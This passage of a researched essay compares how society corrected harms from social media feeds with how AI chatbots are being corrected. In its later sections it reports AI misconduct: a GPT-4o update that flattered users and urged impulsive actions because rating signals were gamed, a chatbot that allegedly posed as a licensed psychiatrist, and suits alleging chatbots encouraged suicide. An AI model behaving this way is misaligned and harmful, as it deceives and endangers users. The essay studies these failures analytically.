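Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes the same argument about switching and urges TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules. The settlement also gives the states a reason to press for this. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent limits, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and two hours across all Meta's apps, and the night block widens to 10 p.m.–7 a.m. Meta then also owes the states up to $5 billion more, provided its richest rivals pay comparable sums. By early December, TikTok and YouTube had declined to commit, according to Infobae. The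 Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, reported that the judge doubted the extra payments would ever come due. She also worried about workarounds and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise them, but said she would not prolong the case "for a tweak".

### The ranking stays

Meta's settlement does not require it to give up personalised recommendations or change the algorithms behind its main feeds, according to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the first witness at the trial, told the Associated Press that this is a serious gap. In Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, he compares the daily limit to letting children have only two hours of alcohol or cigarettes. He wants Meta to deal with what its recommendations do to teenagers, and objects that the settlement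 lets the company define harm. Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices* likewise objects that most of the changes restrict how teenagers use the platform without changing how it works.

The option of a chronological feed only partly addresses concerns about ranked feeds. Meta must offer it to each new teenage account within ten days and then every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect an answer. Teenagers who do nothing keep the ranked feed, where a provocative post can still rank above a thoughtful one. A chronological feed is also not clearly better, since adults who were moved to one in the 2020 election experiments saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

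The daily limit might change the ranking indirectly, because Meta has less reason to build a feed that could hold a teenager for three hours if she can only watch for two. By the *JAMA* estimate, though, the limit would affect fewer than one teenager in twelve. For the others, another minute of watching is worth as much to Meta as before.

Judges seem reluctant to go further. Kentucky's attorney general pointed out that a court had refused at trial to order a chronological feed, and that the states got one only by negotiating. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers think some of the terms would violate the US Constitution if a legislature or a court imposed them, though a company can still agree to them. If these observers are right, the states may be unable to write the same terms into law for TikTok and YouTube, and the tougher second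 phase would depend on those companies agreeing to it.

Of the settlement's terms, adults will notice the age checks most. If Meta uses a commercial method, it may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and 3% of those aged 13 to 15, for adults. These targets don't cover adults mistaken for teenagers. Meta must treat new users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within 14 days, whatever age they give, which will inconvenience adults who do not want to prove theirs. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects to the deal largely because of these checks. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomes the settlement in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) but wants action on the data practices behind the harms.

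### The jury verdicts

Two juries ruled against Meta before it settled. On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that the company had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.

In August a New Mexico court added an order for $567 million to reduce the harm and capped under-18 accounts at 90 hours a month. New Mexico stayed out of the multistate settlement, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement was weaker than what his state had won. The settlement isn't obviously weaker on hours alone. Its limit is two hours a day, compared with about three under New Mexico's cap, but parents can relax the settlement's limit, and it doesn't count messages or long videos.

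In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. That is more than the whole multistate settlement, and Meta says it will appeal, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial* (2026). Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts remain, but few have reached a jury. After the first Los Angeles verdict, the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. When another trial began in late October, Meta settled with both plaintiffs, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

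These cases got past Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. The states and families did so by challenging features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations, and what the companies said about safety. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that Section 230 does not bar that state's design claims against Meta. This strategy probably helps explain why so many of the remedies restrict features, since a court can order a company to switch off a feature without deciding which posts people should see.

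It also made the scientific dispute matter less. A state can show that Meta misled parents without showing that feeds made a generation depressed. The Los Angeles jury did have to decide whether the companies had harmed one young woman, but it could do that from the evidence about her, without settling how large the average effect is. In terms of the four steps of correction, the courts went from noticing to repair while attribution was still incomplete.

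### Laws in Europe, Australia, California and China

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and to offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user. In April 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13. In July it issued preliminary findings that the two services' addictive design also breached the act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender systems. The American states had also objected to personalised recommendations, but they settled for an option to turn them off. Preliminary findings impose nothing on the company, which can reply before the Commission makes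 a final decision. Only a final decision can bring a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Australia went furthest in limiting who may use the platforms. In December 2025 it became illegal for the main social media companies to let anyone under 16 hold an account. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that it had removed access to 756,000 accounts it judged to belong to children under 16, over a period PPC Land gives as seven months. The law evidently made Meta act. But a child may have had several accounts or opened a new one since, so the figure does not show how many children stopped using Instagram or whether they are better off. Béjar said of the American age checks that Meta should answer for "effectiveness, not effort", and that applies here too. Australians who are 16 or older see the same kind of feed as before.

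California passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. Under Meta's settlement, by contrast, a teenager keeps the personalised feed until somebody turns it off. Google and Meta sued over the state's restrictions in November 2025. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge ruled against Meta and TikTok, finding that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, states will have more room to regulate ranking directly than the critics in Jackson's article expect.

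China acted earlier. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies, took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, must not build models that induce addiction, and must register influential algorithms with the government. They must also promote what the rules call mainstream values.

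Compliance with the ban seems to have been incomplete. In November 2024, two years and eight months after the rules took effect, the regulator began a campaign against algorithms that encourage compulsive use or trap people in a narrow range of content. It is also unclear whether the Chinese public gained much control over its feeds. Officials who can tell a company to make its feed less addictive can also tell it which opinions to promote, and Chinese users have little say in either decision.

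### What kind of remedy each one is

| Kind of remedy | Examples | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts what the ranking may optimize | China's 2022 rules; possibly a final EU decision on addictive design | All users |
| Lets someone turn personalised ranking off, or keeps it off until a parent agrees | Digital Services Act, China's rules, Meta's settlement, California's law | All users in the EU and China, minors in the United States |
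| Limits features or hours | Meta's settlement, New Mexico's 90-hour cap | Minors |
| Limits who may use the service | Australia's minimum age, the removal of children under 13 in Meta's settlement | Children under 16 or under 13 |
| Only costs money | The Los Angeles verdict, New Mexico's penalties | Nobody's feed changes |

Governments in the United States and Australia mostly changed who could see the feed, or for how long, and let companies decide what it optimizes for. China is the clearest exception. The remedies in the last row could still matter if companies expected enough of them, since damages make a harmful feature more expensive to keep. One $6 million verdict is too small to have that effect on Meta, but thousands of them would be enough.

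### How long it took

The response lag, from the first documented harm to a binding remedy, depends heavily on which event starts the clock.

| Clock starts | Binding remedy | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2004: Facebook begins opening to colleges, where students' mental health gets worse | Meta's settlement, August 2026 | About 22 years |
| January 2018: Facebook ranks by "meaningful social interactions" | Meta's settlement, August 2026 | 8 years 7 months |
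| January 2018: the same change | EU duties on the largest platforms, August 2023 | 5 years 7 months |
| September 2021: the press publishes Haugen's documents, including research on Instagram and teenage girls | Meta's settlement, August 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
| September 2021: the same documents | Australia's minimum age, December 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| September 2017: the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, attacks recommendation algorithms | China's rules, March 2022 | 4 years 6 months |
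| October 2023: American states sue Meta | Meta's settlement, August 2026 | 2 years 10 months |

The first row overstates the delay, because the study that documented this harm appeared only in 2022 and mostly concerns the years before the News Feed. The last row understates it, because the states sued over evidence that already existed. For teenagers, September 2021 is the most defensible starting date, although Meta's own researchers had the findings earlier. Measuring to February 2027, when most of the changes are due, would add six months to every row that ends with the settlement.

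The three governments took between four and five years to act after the public became alarmed, despite their very different political systems. China was faster than the United States, but by less than one might expect of a state without independent courts. The similar timing may be a coincidence, since there are only three cases and the starting dates are a matter of judgment.

The starting date of January 2018 has a different problem, because the early warnings about that change concerned divisive politics, while the settlement deals with teenagers' compulsive use. The 8 years and 7 months are the wait for a binding remedy of some kind, but none of the American remedies covers how political posts are ranked for adults. The harm that BuzzFeed and Facebook's own data scientists described in 2018 therefore still had no binding remedy in the United States in December 2026, almost nine years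 after the change.

Two thirds of those 8 years and 7 months had passed before the states sued, and they got a binding remedy less than three years later. If that is typical, getting evidence out of companies sooner would shorten the lag more than speeding up trials.

### What the remedies imply for the two readings

An optimist can point to the scale of the response. Attorneys general from both parties joined to make one of the world's largest companies change its products, under a court order and with an outside auditor. Australia and the EU acted separately, despite the companies' lobbying. Nobody first had to prove that social media has a large average effect on its users. On the pessimistic reading, we would expect a worse response to a harm whose causes are still disputed.

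The pessimist can reply that governments found it easiest to act for children. Most people accept that the state may limit what a child does, but far fewer would accept it limiting how long an adult may read the news. A gradual loss of control would work mainly through adults, since they hold the jobs and offices in which people hand decisions to software. The settlement suggests that a society can protect a group it already considers vulnerable, which is encouraging for AI products used by children but less so for those used by adults.

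Supporters of the settlement recognise its limits. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, told Jackson that it is "not perfect" but includes many of the protections her group has fought for. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project, another campaign group, said that only Congress could put such protections on every platform and make them permanent.

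The settlement can also weaken before it expires. If a state settles with Snap, TikTok or YouTube on easier terms, it must loosen Meta's terms to match. For two years, if Meta accepts stricter limits on hours in a state outside the agreement, the states inside it get them too. The daily limit and the night block become optional for Meta around February 2032 unless its rivals have joined by then.

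## Why was it hard for users, companies and politicians to do without the feeds?

Meta's settlement ties the company's limits on teenagers to what its rivals do, because a company that sets limits alone may lose users to companies that don't. Similarly, a student who deletes Instagram loses track of friends who keep it, so she may stay even if she wishes nobody had joined. Companies and users both depend on the feeds in these ways. On the pessimistic reading, this dependence is a large part of why known harms continue, so it matters how strong it was and whom it affected.

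### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes an economics experiment that tested whether people who use TikTok and Instagram are glad that the apps exist, and measured the answer in dollars. More than 1,000 American college students took part, including some who did not use the apps.

The researchers offered real money to encourage honest answers. Each student made a series of choices that showed the smallest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks. The researchers would draw an offer at random, and she could receive it only if it was at least that high. A student who exaggerated might miss an offer she would have liked, and one who asked for too little might have to quit for less than the app was worth to her.

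The amount students wanted for quitting depended on what other people would do. The researchers first asked students to assume that everyone else would keep using the app. Then they asked how much students would want if the other participants at their university also got offers to quit. Finally, they asked about a shutdown covering every participant at the university, including the student answering. Students could say either how much money they would need to accept it or how much they would pay to make it happen. According to the working paper that preceded the article (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), the researchers promised to carry out the shutdown if two thirds of the university's students signed up. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram.

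*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, gives the average answers from users of each app.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She quits and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She quits and other participants also get offers to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

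Suppose that life on a campus without TikTok has a value of zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to her. She wants another $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth

−24 − 55 = −$79.

For Instagram, the two values are −$6 and −$53. A student deciding for herself can choose only between staying on TikTok (−$24) and leaving it (−$79), so she stays, although she and the average user around her would be better off if it were shut down ($0). Understanding this and having perfect self-control would not help her, because no individual can choose the shutdown.

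People who had never joined were also worse off. Among participants without an account, 83% would pay something for a campus without TikTok and 56% for one without Instagram. Users who wished an app did not exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which was the main reason given by 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

The researchers asked the same questions about map apps to check whether students disliked technology companies in general or the wording prompted negative answers. Students still put a large positive value on maps when they considered a shutdown for everyone, and only 5% would prefer a world without them.

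The finding is less secure for Instagram than for TikTok. Users would pay only $6 on average to be rid of Instagram, and only 46% gave it a negative value, compared with 60% for TikTok. But when the researchers asked directly whether users would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. The researchers report that individuals' answers to the two kinds of question are highly correlated, but the share of users who feel trapped depends on how one asks. The participants were students, who may fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the result.

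Even with these doubts, the experiment weakens the optimistic reading's claim that unhappy users cost a company money. Wentworth expected a company to change a feed that its users disliked. But if users dislike the feed and would be worse off quitting while others stay, they may keep visiting, and their visits look the same to the company as those of satisfied users.

The experiment also weakens the pessimistic claim that dependence on the feeds prevents reform, at least for users. The students did not want to quit alone, but on average they would have paid for a rule that applied to everyone. Legislators would have been wrong to fear that such a rule would anger them.

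### What users would lose by leaving

One remedy Sanders and Schneier recommend is making it easier for users to switch platforms. If people stay on a platform because their friends are there, a law that lets them take their connections elsewhere should make it easier to leave. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Aral, Benzell and colleagues estimated how much this would help, using data from 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X.

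Researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up a platform for a month. The averages ran from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. They estimated that direct connections with particular people accounted for 23.7% of this value on Facebook, or about $24 a month, and 8.1% on X, or about $6. Being able to take friends along to a new platform would therefore replace only part of what a user gives up. The rest presumably includes posts by strangers, news and entertainment, which the new platform would also have to supply.

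Aral and colleagues conclude that each platform gives Americans between $53 billion and $215 billion of value a year. But they measured how much money people would accept to leave a platform while others stayed. Students would have wanted $55 to leave TikTok on those terms, yet they would have paid $24 to get rid of it. Part of the estimated value may therefore be compensation for being left out, which people would not need if the platform did not exist.

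### What a company loses by acting alone

Platforms have a simpler reason to hold on to engagement, which is advertising income. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, 97.6% of it from advertising. This income depends on how many ads people see and what advertisers pay for each. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 because it showed 12% more ads at prices 9% higher.

People see more ads when they spend more time in the apps. If a repair made the feed less absorbing and cut advertising revenue by only 1%, Meta would lose almost $2 billion a year, more than the roughly $1.17 billion a year it guaranteed to the states. The loss might be smaller, because advertisers may pay more per ad when there are fewer to buy. Usage can also recover, as it did in Facebook's notification test, though most tests end too soon to show it.

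Competition makes losing users' time more worrying for a company. Meta tells investors that some of its changes to improve users' experience have reduced the time people spend in its apps, and that some users, particularly younger ones, have moved some of their time to rivals. Suppose users spend 50 minutes a day on each of two platforms, and one makes a change that leads them to move five of those minutes to the other. The platforms now have 45 and 55 minutes, so the company that made the change has lost a tenth of its users' time and strengthened its competitor. If both make the change and people spend the saved time offline, both have 45 minutes and neither falls behind.

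The average student would be better off if everyone quit, but the two companies would both earn less if they both made the repair, so they have no reason to agree on it voluntarily. A company gains from a common rule mainly when it already has to follow that rule and its rivals do not. This fits Meta's call for TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits on teenagers.

Companies can also deepen users' dependence. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a social media company can attract users by making it more unpleasant not to use its product, instead of improving the product as companies normally do. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X keeps them from reading full threads. The economists want regulators to look closely at features that mainly make staying away socially harder.

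### People who depend on the ranking formula

Creators, publishers and political campaigns depend on both the platform and the formula that ranks its posts. If a news site gets 40% of its readers from Facebook and a new formula halves the reach of its posts, it loses a fifth of its readers even if its journalism hasn't changed. It cannot take its Facebook followers to another platform, and it may not learn why fewer of them see its posts.

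When YouTube stopped ranking for clicks, video makers who were good at attracting them had to learn to hold viewers' attention instead. People who have succeeded under the current ranking formula therefore have a reason to defend it. Those who might do better under a different one are less likely to speak up, because they don't yet have an audience or know that they would gain one.

BuzzFeed and the Polish party were among the first to warn Facebook about its feed's formula, which suggests that creators and campaigns did not hold up the feed's repair. Because they depended on the feed, they adapted to a formula they disliked and might have preferred to ignore.

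### The law that ordered TikTok's sale

Unlike a student or a single company, a government can change the rules for everyone at once. The United States did this to TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. American officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect sensitive information or influence public opinion. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the app's American operations. At the time, more than 170 million Americans used TikTok.

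On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law banning TikTok unless it was sold. TikTok shut down in the United States the next day, for about 14 hours. On 20 January, President Trump ordered a 75-day delay in enforcement to allow time to negotiate a sale (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*). The 75 days ended in early April, but TikTok did not reach a deal to transfer majority control of its American operations to American investors until late 2025. The app remained available in the meantime.

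Many people had doubted that the ban would take effect. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the economists surveyed 900 young TikTok users, who on average put the chance at 46%. The odds on a betting market implied a 42% chance. Some of this doubt was about the Supreme Court, which had not yet ruled.

This case is a good test of the effects of dependence, because two other explanations for the delay can be ruled out. The court had rejected TikTok's challenge, so the Constitution did not stand in the way, and the law did not depend on proof that the feed harmed its users. The government could have enforced the law but chose not to take the app away from 170 million people. But the delay also has a more generous explanation. Congress preferred a new owner to a shutdown, so the president could argue that waiting for a sale served the law's purpose. The eventual deal did little about proxy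 failure, because the law covered TikTok's ownership and did not specify what the feed should optimize.

Companies also try to stop such laws before they pass. Their spending against any one bill is hard to measure, because American companies report a single quarterly total for federal lobbying and a list of subjects, and do not have to break the total down by bill. The ACCESS Act would make large platforms open their services to users of rival ones. Earlier versions failed in Congress despite support from both parties, and senators introduced another in May 2025. Most bills in Congress fail, so this does not prove that lobbying defeated the earlier versions.

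### Evidence that people can leave

MySpace had many more members than Facebook in the early years but still lost to it, which suggests that dependence on a platform has limits. Aral and colleagues cite evidence that Facebook won by recruiting groups of college friends, while MySpace's members had looser ties to one another. A small network that includes a person's friends can be more useful to them than a large one that doesn't.

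Young people also use several platforms, which makes it easier to drop one. Of the 900 TikTok users in the survey, 94% also used Instagram, 96% used YouTube and 74% used Snapchat. In November 2025 a federal court rejected the US government's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly, after finding that people switch between Meta's apps and its rivals TikTok and YouTube. The government filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

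People move even more readily when others move too. The survey asked each participant how much money she would want for giving up one of the other three apps for four weeks, first if TikTok stayed, and then if either she alone left TikTok or the whole country lost it. Compared with leaving alone, a national ban led more people to raise the value they put on the other app than to lower it, by 25 percentage points for Instagram, 16 for YouTube and 15.5 for Snapchat. The Snapchat result is especially informative because people use the app mostly to message friends. It was no more valuable to someone who left TikTok alone, but it became more valuable if her friends were also looking for somewhere else to go.

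A challenge at the University of Chicago showed something similar with actual behaviour. More than 800 undergraduates, almost 11% of the total, agreed to limit Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day for two weeks and uploaded screenshots to prove it. So people will cut back when their friends do. However, for every ten minutes they gave up, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies where people quit alone, only 9% to 41% of the freed time went to such apps. The Chicago challenge had no control group and used data from Nomo, which Bursztyn founded, so the 86% substitution rate is only a rough estimate.

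Together, these results suggest that people depend much less on any particular platform than on having some feed that their friends also use. The collapse of MySpace is therefore less encouraging than it first appears, because its users moved to Facebook, which later ranked their posts by engagement. Companies also have more reason to fear their rivals. If users could not leave, Meta could make its feed duller without losing them.

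Governments have also passed laws despite heavy use of social media and phones, though these laws restrict children, who cannot vote. Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts when Meta alone had hundreds of thousands of accounts that it would later judge to belong to them. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia restricted or banned phones in schools, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. Such rules suit the problem in their experiment, because a pupil who puts her phone away misses less if everyone else has to do the same.

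### How much of the delay was dependence?

Companies' dependence on the feeds best explains what they did. Zuckerberg refused to limit reshare chains if doing so would reduce engagement by much, although no law prevented such limits and his data scientists already had evidence of a problem. His most likely reasons were money and fear of rivals. But neither was at stake when Facebook was slow to fix the weight its feed gave angry reactions, so managers' reluctance to judge what users post also caused delay.

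Dependence on the feeds explains less about why laws came late. Congress voted to force a sale or ban of TikTok when it had 170 million American users, which suggests that heavy use does not prevent legislation when politicians agree on a threat and treat it as urgent. Politicians had no such agreement about what feeds should show, and ITIF is right that people still want opposite things from their feeds. TikTok's large number of users probably mattered more after the law passed, when the government had to enforce it.

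Comparing Europe with the United States helps to separate the other causes. All European users have had a right to a feed without profiling since 2023, while American adults still have no such right under federal law. Users' dependence is unlikely to explain the difference, because Europeans and Americans use many of the same apps. Free-speech law is a more likely reason, because American courts are wary of orders about what a company shows people. Another likely reason is that most of the companies are American, so American politicians have more to lose by hurting them.

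For teenagers, the same comparison suggests that free-speech law was not the main cause of delay in the United States. After the press published Haugen's documents, Australia reached a binding remedy only eight months sooner than the United States. The law had a clearer influence on the form of the American remedy, which did not change how feeds rank posts. Most of the four years or more that each country took must have had other causes, such as doubt about the science, slow access to evidence and competition from other political problems.

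Scientific doubt probably does most to justify inaction on how feeds affect adults and politics. Experiments have found small effects of feeds on hostility, so a legislator could reasonably decline to act even if nobody lobbied her and no voter used Facebook. The lack of an American law on how platforms rank political posts is therefore weak evidence of dependence on the feeds. Meta's refusal to risk its engagement metric is stronger evidence, because its managers had the data, the authority to act and a specific fix available.

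## Are AI chatbots being corrected faster than social media was?

Chatbots are a second test of the optimistic and pessimistic readings. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after years of public argument about social media feeds, so it could learn from what had gone wrong with them. But chatbots share the feeds' main weakness, because companies train them partly on how users react. In April 2025 this caused a proxy failure much like YouTube's clickbait problem, and OpenAI fixed it within a week.

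### The flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in detail. In the last stage of training, the company gives a model prompts, rates its responses with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking formula shape a social media feed.

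In an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of giving better answers, which makes sycophancy a case of proxy failure.

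An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Half of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up, and 90% would give one to the flattering answer. If the ratings have a weight of *w*, the scores are

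candid answer: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

and the flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds 0.5. Now suppose that three teams each make a change that raises *w* from zero by 0.2. With any one of these changes, the candid answer still leads by 0.90 to 0.78. With all three, *w* is 0.6 and the flattering answer leads by 1.14 to 1.10.

A test of the combined model would reveal the problem only if it measured candour. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests of the combined update tracked sycophancy. The update generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, as the users in the example would. Some of the experts who talk to each new model before launch thought that this one "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the test results.

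OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By 2 May it had published two explanations and called the launch "the wrong call".

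Facebook, by comparison, took more than a year to stop rewarding angry reactions after its own scientists had confirmed the problem. But OpenAI's problem was easy to fix for several reasons. The flattery appeared suddenly, so users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI knew which update had caused it, still had the earlier version, and lost little by going back to it. If the same shift had come in a dozen small steps over a year, users would have had no clear point of comparison.

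OpenAI could also have noticed sooner. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not made a test for it part of the launch process. Neither of its two explanations gives a figure for how flattering the update was, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much flattery remained in the version OpenAI restored.

To keep the repair in place, OpenAI then committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch and to holding back any model that behaved badly, even if its A/B tests looked good. In the shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. No law required any of this, and the commitments soon conflicted with what some users wanted.

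### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that users got no notice period, since the old models disappeared as soon as an account received the new one. Thousands of people protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and brought the model back for paying customers.

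*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. A student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief for an audience, so these percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Attachment wasn't limited to English speakers, though. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese comment from someone who had cried all morning and compared the lost model to a close friend.

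On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August, but users got 15 days. Organisations with business, enterprise or education plans could use the model in their own customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some individuals tried to build their own copies using OpenAI's API, through which programmers access its models.

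In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it. Users who protested the removal had therefore become strongly dependent on the model within 15 months. Their protest delayed its retirement by 190 days.

The number of people who depended on the model is less clear. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates how attached people were, because only paying customers could choose the model after August, while the total appears to include free users. A small minority was still enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision once.

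An optimist can point out that the delay lasted only six months and that the great majority of users moved on, but a pessimist can reply that the same attachment also made a safety measure unpopular. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The switching was partly a response to the risk that distressed people would rely on the chatbot too much. According to Wu, such changes became part of the controversy.

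*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment itself a safety problem. This can happen without the model planning it, because if companies train models to please people, the most pleasing ones will gain the most defenders. But some users had reasons other than grief to object. Wu's study of 61,846 posts up to March 2026 found that many users questioned whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably. Someone who has adapted her work to a tool can reasonably object when it disappears overnight.

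This dependence also differs from students' dependence on TikTok, which would have eased if everyone had left together. A person who thinks of GPT-4o as a friend gains nothing when other people lose theirs too, so a law that applied to everybody would not soften the loss. But she has less reason to stay with one company, because her friends don't need to be there. In one of the posts Lai collected, a user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, Google's chatbot.

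### Lawsuits over minors and vulnerable users

The most serious allegations against chatbot companies concern deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide seven months earlier after becoming deeply attached to its chatbots. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI and Google settled her case and four others in January 2026. The terms were not available at the time, so it is unclear whether they required Character.AI to change its product. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025, about a year after Garcia sued.

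Kentucky also sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Pennsylvania followed in May after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the service still had more than 20 million monthly users, and the company said it would shut the service down if no suitable buyer came forward.

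Lawsuits may therefore threaten a small chatbot company in a way they have never threatened Meta. It is unclear how much of Character.AI's trouble came from the courts, since the company also blames regulation and operations.

OpenAI faces a larger set of cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes further suits over a murder-suicide in Connecticut and a shooting at Florida State University. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another mother's case and notes that Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman. In October 2026 lawyers filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy and two for people who say months of conversation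 with ChatGPT brought on psychosis.

The plaintiffs have not yet proved these claims, and we can't infer from individual tragedies how often chatbots harm people or help those who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. The suits do show how quickly lawyers have applied what they learned from social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented the families in all five settled Character.AI cases and represents the plaintiffs in one of the October suits against OpenAI. The claims also resemble those that succeeded against Meta. The families in the October cases allege product liability and negligence, which lets their lawyers challenge how OpenAI built the chatbot.

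### Teen accounts and new laws

An Associated Press article carried by Education Week compares how long companies took to introduce accounts for teenagers. OpenAI introduced them in August 2026, about four years after it launched ChatGPT. Meta introduced them on Instagram in 2024, twelve years after it bought the app. OpenAI's accounts prohibit romantic conversations and any suggestion that the chatbot has personal feelings for the user.

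The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because in 2012 few people knew that teenagers' use of Instagram could be a problem. It is fairer to count from when strong public evidence appeared. The press published Haugen's documents about Instagram and teenage girls in 2021, and Meta introduced teen accounts three years later. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, and OpenAI introduced teen accounts the following year. By either measure, OpenAI took roughly a third as long. The Associated Press suggests that the scrutiny of social media may have spurred AI companies to act sooner. If so, society learned something from the earlier failure.

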